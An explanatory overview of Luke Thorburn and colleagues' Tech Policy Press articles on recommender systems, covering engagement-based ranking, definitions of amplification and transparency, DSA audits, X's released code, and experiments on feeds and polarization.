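# Luke Thorburn's Tech Policy Press articles on recommender systems and platform regulation

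## How feeds are ranked, and who wrote the six articles

Luke Thorburn, a computer scientist at King's College London, co-wrote six articles between May 2022 and August 2024 for Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and public policy. The articles are about recommender systems, the software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user of a platform. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all use them. Critics blame these systems for radicalizing users, for flooding teenagers with eating-disorder videos and for political bias. The articles cover how to find out whether such charges are true, and what a law could reasonably require of the companies that run them.

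### From millions of items to one screen

Platforms treat their algorithms as proprietary, but much about them is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together a description of a typical system from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same stages on every platform.

The platform starts with everything it could show. Automated moderation filters remove or flag material that the law or the platform's rules forbid. Millions of items may remain, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens an app, so a second stage, candidate generation, cuts the pool to roughly 500. On Facebook and Twitter (now X) in 2022, the candidates were mostly recent posts from accounts the user followed. YouTube's homepage had no such shortlist, so a smaller and less accurate version of the main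 model made the first cut.

The platform then ranks the items. Machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that the user will click on, share, reply to or linger over each item. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight reflecting how much it values that action, then adds up the results to score the item. These actions are commonly called engagement, and ordering items mainly by such a score is called engagement-based ranking.

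Two invented posts show the arithmetic. One explains how to mend a bicycle puncture and the other mocks a politician. Suppose the models predict the following for one user:

| Invented post | Click | Share | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puncture repair | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Political mockery | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Let a click have a weight of 1, a share 2 and a reply 1. The repair post scores (1 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.01) = 0.39. The mockery scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.36, so the puncture comes first. Now suppose the company wants more conversation and raises the weight of a reply to 5. The repair post climbs slightly, to 0.43, while the mockery jumps to 0.60 and takes the top place. Neither the posts nor the user has changed. (The order flips once the reply weight passes 1.6.)

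Some companies choose whichever combination of weights best predicts that users will keep coming back. A weight can be negative, such as the one on the chance that someone will press "See Fewer Posts Like This". Weights may also need adjusting when the interface changes. If a platform enlarges the "like" button, more people press it, so each press means less. As Thorburn and colleagues point out, no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, and the formula also includes terms unrelated to it. If a classifier put the chance that the mocking post is abusive at 0.3, and the platform gave that estimate a weight of −1, the post's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and the puncture post would rank first again.

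The formula scores every item separately, so the top of the list can fill up with posts about the same outrage. A final stage reorders the list for variety. Instagram's Explore view penalized successive posts from one author, and YouTube experimented with a cap on how many similar videos could appear close together. A separate system adds advertisements.

That account describes the platforms of 2022, and the details will have changed since then, but the core has not. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) still describes feeds as ranked largely by predicted views, clicks and watch time.

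### The case for engagement, and the case against

Thorburn, Stray and Bengani run a blog called Understanding Recommenders at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. In March 2022 they argued that watching a person's choices cannot reveal what that person wants or what is best for them (CHAI, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?*, 2022). Weeks later they examined why platforms optimize for engagement despite known harms, and concluded that the practice is probably here to stay (CHAI, *What’s Right and What’s Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement*, 2022).

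One argument for ranking by engagement is that the data is plentiful. People click, scroll and linger all day, whereas a platform can survey only a small fraction of its users. Engagement also reflects some of what people value. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Stray argued that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it, and that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them.

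There is also strong evidence, mostly from on-platform experiments, that engagement-based ranking keeps people using a platform. These experiments, also called A/B tests, randomly assign groups of users on a real platform to different designs and compare the results. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public results. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Predicting engagement may not account for all of these differences, since the ordinary feeds also used many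 other signals.

But retention is also behaviour, so it cannot answer the objection that people's behaviour may not reflect what they value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note that many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. They think the problem is more basic than any company's incentives and lies in the assumption that what users do shows what they want. The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further in *Like It or Not*, arguing that the standard justification for recommenders, that they satisfy people's preferences and so make them better off, gives these systems no coherent normative foundation.

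The other main objection concerns which posts rank highest. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden found in 2021 that Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" by users. Cunningham and colleagues list about a dozen such results, and also report two that point the other way. In the 2020 tests, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. This is probably because the ordinary feeds penalized low-quality material as well as ranking for engagement, and a chronological feed largely lacks those penalties.

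### Ranking on other signals

If engagement is useful but flawed, platforms have to decide what to add to it. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Stray, grew out of a day-long workshop. The 18 participants, from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, tried to agree on what the industry had learned. Much of the public evidence they could cite comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took out of Facebook, so it is heavily weighted toward one company.

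Their best-supported alternative is a quality score, a rating of an item that is the same for every user, such as the probability that a headline is clickbait. Facebook once removed many of these scores from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. So ranking by quality can increase use, but the gain may take months or years to appear, and launch tests usually last a week or two. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse numbers now for better ones in two years.

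Platforms can also survey users about individual items ("Is this post worth your time?") and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven companies at the workshop already did this. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding such a prediction to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. The predictions are rough, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Several companies said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

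User controls work less well, because at most a few percent of people use them. The small X in the corner of a Facebook post is a partial exception. When Facebook used clicks on the X to predict what people would dislike, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

A blunter remedy is to change the weights for one kind of content. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Under that rule, the mocking post in the example above would keep only its 0.20 for clicks and rank below the puncture post, however high the reply weight was. Two other platforms represented at the workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health posts.

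None of this had much measurable effect on people's attitudes. According to the workshop paper, a ranking change usually shifts well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely people differ on a scale) after one to six months.

Two later studies bear on that. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized ranking combined with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarized and led it to consume more ideologically extreme material. This is evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't establish how much the effect matters amid everything else people see.

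The larger test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray led and which has more than forty authors, including Thorburn. Because the team had no access to the platforms' own systems, participants installed a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X on their desktop computers. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones, and another added news from credible outlets with varied political leanings.

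In the pooled results, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization (dislike and distrust of people on the other political side) by 0.027 standard deviations. That means the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this with the American trend, in which the gap widens by about 0.6 points a year. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge.

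The polarization result met the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but the study had ten main outcomes, so that would be weak evidence on its own. However, all five alternative rankings shifted polarization in the same direction, and a ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had already found a drop of 2.1 points. The effect is probably real and certainly small, well within the range that the workshop had led people to expect. A platform might achieve more, since the extension did not work on phones and gave nobody a reason to write different posts. The results for time spent may be more useful to regulators, because they are evidence against the assumption that any departure from the existing ranking must drive away a company's audience.

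### Thorburn and the six articles

Thorburn began his doctorate in 2021 at a training centre for safe and trusted AI. He told the centre's news page (STAI CDT, 2023) that he and his co-authors started the blog for people in policy and civil society who may have no technical background. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, says on its profile page *Luke Thorburn* that filings or opinions in three US Supreme Court cases involving Google and the trade association NetChoice have cited the blog.

 

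By the same account, he has consulted for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on regulating recommender systems, and has advised Meta on the collective alignment of AI systems. He researches how recommenders can escalate conflict, and has worked on bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Luke Thorburn*, also lists a fellowship at the AI & Democracy Foundation and an interest in using algorithms to support peace processes.

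Thorburn wrote the first five articles with Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, and Priyanjana Bengani, a research fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. He wrote the sixth with Nathaniel Lubin, Kalie Mayberry and Manon Revel, all with ties to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

- 19 May 2022, with Stray and Bengani: *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* argues that "amplification", a disputed term for the extra spread a platform is said to give an item, is too ambiguous for use in law.
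- 8 August 2022, with Stray and Bengani: *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* separates four things that "transparency" can mean, namely documentation, data, code and research.
- 17 April 2023, with Stray and Bengani: *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* urges researchers to drop the metaphors and measure how engagement, recommendations and beliefs act on one another.
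- 28 April 2023, with Stray and Bengani: *Making Amplification Measurable* proposes a definition of amplification that compares one algorithm with another while holding user behaviour constant.
- 3 June 2024, with Stray and Bengani: *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* makes the case that regulators need on-platform experiments more than any other kind of disclosure.
- 28 August 2024, with Lubin, Mayberry and Revel: *Underexplored Ways to Regulate Social Media* picks out six kinds of regulation that lawmakers have neglected, three concerning product design and three concerning markets. It builds on a longer study in the MIT Science Policy Review, for which Berkman Klein Center (2024) also lists Dylan Moses and Andrew West as authors.

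## 2022: What amplification and transparency mean

US platforms are mostly not liable for what their users post, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating them as its publisher. By spring 2022, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would remove this protection for posts that a platform's algorithm had "amplified". The draft Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, also used the word, but neither it nor the bills defined the term precisely.

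In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being a judge who must decide whether a platform amplified a defamatory post. Even with full access to the platform's internal data, the judge's answer depends on which of three common meanings of "amplification" the judge uses.

### Reach compared with a baseline

Some people say a post was amplified if it reached more users than it would have under a different design. The Health Misinformation Act, a 2021 Senate bill, was based on a similar idea. It targeted algorithms that promoted health misinformation but made an exception for a "neutral mechanism" such as chronological order.

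Twitter offered a rare chance to measure the difference, because the users it had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 were a random 1% of the total. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared those users with a random sample of everyone else. Their measure, slightly simplified, is:

amplification ratio = share of the algorithmic group who saw the posts ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them

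Suppose that on one day 6% of the algorithmic group and 4% of the chronological group see at least one post by a party. The ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which the researchers would report as 50% amplification. A post counted as seen if at least half of it was on screen for half a second. Someone who saw twenty of the party's posts that day would count once.

The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. But when the researchers calculated amplification separately for each politician in Canada, Britain and the US, they found no significant link with party.

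Both results can be true because the ratio counts the people reached, and politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 4% of the chronological group and 6% of the algorithmic group. Each politician's ratio is 1.5. In party A, the two politicians reach the same 4% of people on the chronological feed but separate audiences on the algorithmic feed, 12% in all, so the party's ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. In party B, the audiences never overlap, so the party reaches 8% on the chronological feed and 12% on the algorithmic feed, a ratio of 1.5. Party A looks twice as amplified as party B, although their politicians have the same individual ratios. If a statute says only "amplify," a judge would have to choose whether to measure by party or by individual politician.

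This was also an unusually easy case. Legislators' accounts are easy to list, but measuring the amplification of health misinformation would require classifying every post on the platform. Few companies keep a control group for years, so in most cases an expert would have to simulate the alternative feed and guess how people would have posted on it. The judge would also need a threshold, such as 10% more viewers than the baseline. Many researchers who could do this work have ties to the platforms, which would make them less credible as independent witnesses.

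A chronological feed isn't neutral either. It rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. A list of everything new on Spotify or YouTube would be useless. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' chronological and ranked Twitter timelines and found that news outlets were far more dominant in the chronological ones.

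A deeper problem is that the platform's past recommendations helped determine which accounts each user follows, and so what a chronological feed contains. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute demonstrates this by simulating 100 users who are alike in every relevant way. For 50 rounds, an algorithm gives some of them an undeserved boost, and users follow some of the accounts they see. By then the boosted accounts have gained enough extra followers that the chronological feed favours them too. If the algorithm keeps giving them a small boost, the ratio falls below 1, as if the algorithm were holding them back. Even a large boost barely shows in the ratio. The simulation is very simple, but any baseline built on who follows whom will hide past favouritism.

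Researchers still use "amplification" for different quantities. The 2023 comparison of Twitter timelines subtracts an account's posts in the chronological timelines from its posts in the ranked ones. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X during that year's US presential election, adapts the Twitter ratio but uses what politically balanced test accounts saw as its baseline. A positive score in that study can mean that left-leaning accounts saw more of somebody than balanced accounts did, so it does not measure a difference from a chronological timeline. Thorburn and his co-authors proposed their own measurable definition in 2023.

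Luca Belli, who worked on the Twitter study, still thinks amplification is worth tracking. In *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, Wisniak and Belli (2024) concede that there is no agreed definition. They suggest that platforms publish live "nutrition labels" showing which creators get the most exposure for the size of their following, and how much of that exposure comes from people who don't follow them. Platforms could calculate both figures without comparing the feed to a hypothetical alternative. The figures would be useful to the public, but a judge couldn't use them to determine what the algorithm had caused.

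### Mere distribution and lack of control

People often use "amplified" to mean only "shown". The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, a House bill, covered personalized algorithms that made a "material enhancement" to the prominence of some information relative to other information. Because a screen has limited room, moving any post up does this to some degree. A judge would struggle to tell amplification from ordinary ranking, or from an editor choosing what goes on the front page. A platform might be liable for failing to suppress a post, which comes close to making the content itself illegal.

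Others use "amplification" to mean showing users posts they didn't ask for, or whose appearance they can't explain. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act took this approach. It would have exempted results that a user "specifically searches for" and ordering that is "obvious, understandable, and transparent to a reasonable user", such as by date, alphabetically, at random or by number of views. But if somebody searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians, it's unclear whether they asked for those. A good news recommender is also valuable partly because people don't know what to ask for. And a simple rule doesn't guarantee results that users can explain, since users soon learn to exploit it.

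Stray and colleagues advised lawmakers to state exactly what they meant. If the worry is harmful content, a law could refer to posts that reached a stated number of people on a stated measure, or whose reach was a stated percentage higher than it would have been under another system. Lawmakers would then have to argue openly that the harm outweighs the right to speak. If the worry is control, the law could refer to posts the user did not ask to see, and if it is secrecy, to posts the platform showed without disclosing why. These wordings suggest different remedies, such as slowing the spread of viral posts, giving users a choice of feed, or requiring explanations. They also expose gaps, because a lawmaker who compares a post's reach with what it would have been under another system has to say which system.

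### Speech and reach

The article quotes Daphne Keller, a former associate general counsel at Google. She had already set out the constitutional objections in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2021. She argued that American courts treat a law that burdens speech because of its content much like one that bans it. In *United States v. Playboy*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on pornographic cable channels even though the limits fell short of a ban. A law against amplifying certain posts would therefore face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly drawn means. Platforms that feared lawsuits would also demote lawful posts to be safe.

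Keller doubted that reach was the right thing to regulate. If platforms can reliably recognize illegal posts, the law should presumably require them to delete those posts. If they can't, liability for amplification will produce the same mistakes as liability for hosting. She saw more promise in privacy and competition law, and in "circuit breakers" that cap how fast any post can spread, regardless of its content. But circuit breakers would disproportionately slow breaking news, including videos like the one of George Floyd's death.

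*Amplified Speech*, a law-review article by a professor at the University of Southern California, defines amplification as the size of an audience. It argues that people need to speak freely to form their own minds and win others' respect, but they don't need millions of listeners for that. An audience of 500,000 does not improve a speaker's thinking 5,000 times as much as an audience of 100. Beyond some size, the main reason to protect reach is its value to public debate. The article concludes that courts should allow carefully drawn rules that keep mass media open to varied views, and should judge them by the less strict test they apply to rules on the time and place of speech.

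This is a serious case for changing the doctrine, but it would save little of the legislation that Stray and colleagues examined. The argument permits only viewpoint-neutral rules that rely on broad structural changes, so a bill aimed at health misinformation would probably still fail. The Supreme Court has since moved in the other direction, treating some curated feeds as the platforms' own expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

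### Recommendations in court and in later bills

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube should be held liable for recommending Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, because the family seemed to have no viable claim in any case. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day, the justices described recommendation algorithms as indifferent to the nature of the content.

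A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only information from others, did not protect it. It suggested that the case might be different if she had searched for the video. This is close to the idea of amplification as something the user didn't ask for, though the court didn't have to define the word. Another appeals court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) and treated algorithmic arrangement as part of ordinary publishing. If the reasoning in *Anderson* prevails, a platform that claims free-speech protection for its feed may lose Section 230 protection for it.

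It is unclear what part, if any, the authors' work played in these arguments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the authors' blog was cited in three Supreme Court cases, but not whether the citations were in judges' opinions or in briefs. Anyone with an interest in a case can cite a blog in a brief, so the citations are not evidence that the authors influenced a ruling.

Some later bills use words other than "amplification". The Kids Online Safety Act, reintroduced in the Senate in May 2025, defines a personalized recommendation system as one that suggests, promotes or ranks content using personal data. SB 771, a California bill that the governor vetoed that October, referred to algorithms that "relay" content. The EU kept "amplification" in the final DSA but still doesn't define it. Article 34 requires very large platforms to consider the amplification of illegal content when they assess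 their risks. The vagueness matters less in a risk assessment, where a company can choose a measure and explain it, than in an American liability case, where a court has to reach a verdict.

### Four kinds of transparency

In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (August 2022), Stray and colleagues did the same for "transparency", dividing it into documentation, data, code and research.

Documentation is a company's own explanation of its system. Some of it is for individual users, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?". Some is for the public and regulators, and could include lists of what a platform promotes and demotes, or a log of major changes. In both cases, readers have to trust that the company's account is accurate. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, catalogued 210 explanations, labels and controls in the apps of six platforms. About 82% of them helped users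 understand what the platform was doing, but only 14% led to a history, log or other record that a user could check. Of those about recommendations, 7% led to such a record.

Data lets researchers and journalists see what happened on a platform. They have often asked for the number of people who saw each post, since a thousand shares mean something different if ten thousand people saw the post than if ten million did. Privacy is a real obstacle to releasing data, because adding random noise to protect users can make earlier findings hard to replicate. But companies also release faulty data or withdraw access. Facebook gave academics a data set that turned out to omit roughly half of its American users, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts.

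The authors used "research" to mean the results of companies' internal studies, collaborations with academics, and audits. Outsiders need experiments to learn what a feed does to people, which is the central point of the authors' 2024 article.

They expected code on its own to reveal little. How much users see of some type of content depends on its weight, but also on how much of it other people post and how users respond. In the invented example of the puncture and the politician, raising the weight of a reply put the mocking post first only because the user was six times as likely to reply to it as to the other post. If the user had been equally likely to reply to both, no reply weight could have changed the order.

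### X's published code

Twitter published much of its recommender code in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would see. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that key parameters, model weights and the data were missing. An accompanying file did give some ranking weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like.

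Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of X's code released in September 2025, which is about 615,000 lines long. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code. At 13 points, they reached something X had not released. The models that predict engagement were missing, and all 30 ranking weights were set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. X's language model, Grok, could label posts as spam or "low quality", but the release included neither its instructions nor any definition of the labels. The switches for Grok's filters were off by default, so nobody outside X could tell whether it used them.

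The release could also mislead, because it included old code that no longer ran. That code had 36 references to missing settings, which a careless auditor might have reported as secrets.

X released a rewritten system in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Musk promised a new release every four weeks. X's notes (2026) describe a May update that lets outsiders run the ranking process from start to finish. In August X published ranking weights, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. Bekavac and Mayer did not study the rewritten system, which may have closed some of the gaps they found.

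Publishing the weights is real progress, since anyone can now see that X made replies count for less. But the 5.0 multiplies a prediction about one user and one post, and without data on those predictions, nobody can tell whether the change demoted quarrels or friendly conversations. The authors' 2022 judgment has held up well on this point, though they may have underrated code as evidence of what a company intends. The 2023 release showed that X multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Outsiders would have struggled to find those numbers from the feeds alone. The explicit boosts no longer operated in the 2025 code. The checkmark still fed into the ranking model, but the release did not show whether it helped or hurt a post's ranking.

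### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The authors were more hopeful about audits. An auditor could inspect code, settings and user data in private, which would bring most of the benefits of making them public. In 2022 the authors knew of no good example of a completed recommender audit.

Article 37 of the DSA now requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The first reports, mostly by accounting and consulting firms, came out in late 2024. The auditors have access similar to what Thorburn and his co-authors had imagined, but a narrower task. They judge whether the company has met its legal duties and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company may remove confidential material before publication. A platform can earn a positive opinion for diligently assessing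 the risks to teenagers, but readers still won't know how its feed affects them. Thorburn and his co-authors partly foresaw this problem. They noted that the law listed concerns such as public health and elections without saying how to assess them, and that measuring many harms would require experiments, which stretches the meaning of "audit".

Independent researchers have not filled the gap. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one was about news apps. They also note that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not over how it ranks posts. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared.

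## 2023: Measuring amplification and feedback loops

On 28 April 2023, Stray and colleagues proposed a definition of "amplification" in *Making Amplification Measurable*. They had called the word too ambiguous for the law, but expected researchers to keep using it. They defined "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in how widely some content spreads under one algorithm compared with another, "holding user behavior constant".

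Anyone who reports an amplification figure should state which content it covers, which alternative algorithm serves as the baseline, and what period it applies to. The figure should count impressions (the number of times people saw the content) rather than likes or shares, which depend more on users. It should also separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of what people choose to click and post, which is much harder.

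### Computing relative amplification

The article gives no formula, but the simplest would be:

amplification = (impressions per user under algorithm A ÷ impressions per user under algorithm B) − 1

Suppose a platform randomly assigns 1,000 users to algorithm A and 1,000 to algorithm B for a week. If health misinformation gets 6,000 impressions under A and 4,000 under B, then A amplifies it by 50% relative to B. The calculation requires a log of impressions, two algorithms running side by side and a rule for deciding which posts count. Researchers should publish the rule, along with how often human raters agreed or a classifier made mistakes, because the amount of "fake news" varies greatly with the definition.

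The Twitter study counted the people reached, so a party could look more amplified than any of its politicians. Counting impressions removes this puzzle because impressions add up. If each politician gets 50% more of them, so does the party. But a few people who scroll all day can dominate the total.

The difficult part of measuring amplification is holding behaviour constant. If one party's posts get many impressions, the algorithm may favour them, or people may click on them more. A new algorithm also changes what people click on and what creators post, which in turn changes what the algorithm shows. Thorburn and his co-authors suggest running on-platform experiments, having participants follow a script (such as always clicking on the third video), and carefully separating what happened before and after. None of these fully solves the problem. An experiment starts with two similar groups,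 but they soon adapt to different feeds. A script keeps behaviour constant but doesn't reflect how real people behave.

The definition is also hard to reconcile with the article's advice about time. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt to a change. Creators adapt too. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. A regulator would want to know the effect after users and creators have adapted, but by then behaviour is no longer constant. The authors concede that researchers may be able to estimate only short-run effects.

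The definition meets one of the 2022 objections by distinguishing amplification from mere distribution. It also requires people to name a baseline, although the authors still think no baseline is neutral and would rather compare several algorithms. It doesn't determine how much amplification is too much, and it doesn't undo past favouritism, since both algorithms start from the same lists of follows. The definition is useful for comparing two designs but of little use in a defamation case. The judge in the 2022 article, for example, had to rule on a single defamatory post, whose history nobody can rerun under a different algorithm.

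### From bubbles to feedback loops

*From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, published eleven days earlier, centres on the behaviour that this definition holds constant. Cass Sunstein had popularized "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and Eli Pariser had popularized "filter bubble" in 2011. Researchers then defined the terms to suit their data. The article cites one study that measured how much of people's news browsing was on sites with the opposite politics, and another that measured the average political slant of YouTube's recommendations. Somebody who reads only conservative news sites but gets balanced recommendations on YouTube would be in a bubble by the first measure but not the second, so the results can't settle whether bubbles exist.

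Thorburn and his co-authors proposed instead studying a feedback loop between what people engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think. For example, someone watches a few partisan videos, the platform shows them more, their views shift, and they become keener on partisan videos. A study of the loop has to measure what people think as well as what they are shown, because a narrow feed is much less worrying if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

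The authors found some evidence for every link. As expected, engagement affects what people see, because recommenders are designed to respond to it. When researchers programmed bots to watch partisan or unhealthy weight-loss videos, platforms recommended more of them. But bots watch a narrower range of videos than people do, so these studies can greatly overstate how much extreme material a real user would get.

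It is less clear whether the feed affects what people think. Political advertising has small effects on voting preferences, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect on voting. In one experiment, Facebook increased turnout with a message at the top of the feed. In another, it changed the emotions people expressed by altering the emotions in the posts they saw. Average effects might look small because only a few people respond strongly, or because views shift only after long exposure to the same themes.

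The evidence that thoughts affect engagement comes from research on selective exposure, the tendency to engage more with content that fits what one already thinks. On average the tendency is weak. People seek out content they agree with more than they avoid content they disagree with, and strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with the other side. Changing people's beliefs to see what they click on is difficult and often unethical, so many experiments vary something else, such as whether like counts are visible.

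A platform's algorithm directly controls only how engagement affects the feed. Psychology and the rest of society determine how the feed affects thoughts and how thoughts affect engagement.

Weak links matter because their effects multiply. Suppose, in an example that is not from the article, that a person's engagement with partisan videos rises by one unit. The platform responds by showing 0.5 units more of them. Each extra unit shown shifts the person's views by 0.1 units, and each unit of shift in views raises engagement by 0.3 units. The first trip round the loop therefore adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015 units of engagement, and the second adds 0.015 × 0.015, or about 0.0002. Even if the cycle never ends, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.015), or about 1.015, so the loop adds only about 1.5% to the initial change. To double that change, the three effects would have to multiply to 0.5, which means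 about 0.8 each if they were equal.

A feed can still do harm without any loop, since seeing a lot of hateful material can affect someone. The sum assumes that the effects stay the same size and that views settle after each round, but the effects of years of exposure might build up.

### The proposed study of extremist video

Stray and colleagues sketched how to test whether a video platform pushes people toward violent extremism. A classifier would rate how extreme each video is. Engagement would be the probability that a user watches at least two minutes of an offered video, given its extremity and its position in the feed. The test would also track the average extremity of the recommendations and use a survey, the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale, to measure users' attitudes.

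Three experiments with real users, each lasting perhaps six months, would then test the links:

- A browser extension secretly engages with extreme videos in the background, and the researchers see how the recommendations change.
- The researchers add more extreme or less extreme videos to people's feeds and survey their views before and after.
- The researchers track what those same people go on to watch, now that the experiment has made their views less extreme.

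The authors saw an ethical problem with adding extreme videos, and suggested that perhaps the researchers should only make feeds milder. That would protect participants, but the study could then show only that milder feeds reduce sympathy for violence, and more extreme feeds might not have an equal and opposite effect. The background clicking is also risky, because it would make real users' recommendations more extreme unless the extension also hid the results.

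If all three experiments succeeded, a loop would be likely but not proved. In the invented example, the average effect of 0.1 on views could mean that half of users shift by 0.2 and the other half not at all. The average effect of 0.3 on engagement could come entirely from that other half, at 0.6 each. Both experiments would then find an effect, but no user would have a complete loop. If the same half had both effects, one pass through the loop would add 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 for them, four times the figure from the averages.

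The test of how thoughts affect engagement is also weak because, after months of milder videos, people might watch fewer extreme ones out of habit, without any change in their views. A more direct test would randomly assign users to two groups and break the feedback loop for one of them. That group's feed would ignore anything they did after the test began, while the other group's feed would respond to engagement as usual. A difference in views between the groups months later would be the effect of the whole loop. But this test would require the platform's cooperation, which outsiders rarely get.

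### Experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit

Two large experiments have since tested whether the feed affects what people think. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in November 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

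The 1,256 people who finished the study each took part in one of two ten-day experiments, both with a control group. After three days without changes, a browser extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in the other. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more became 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

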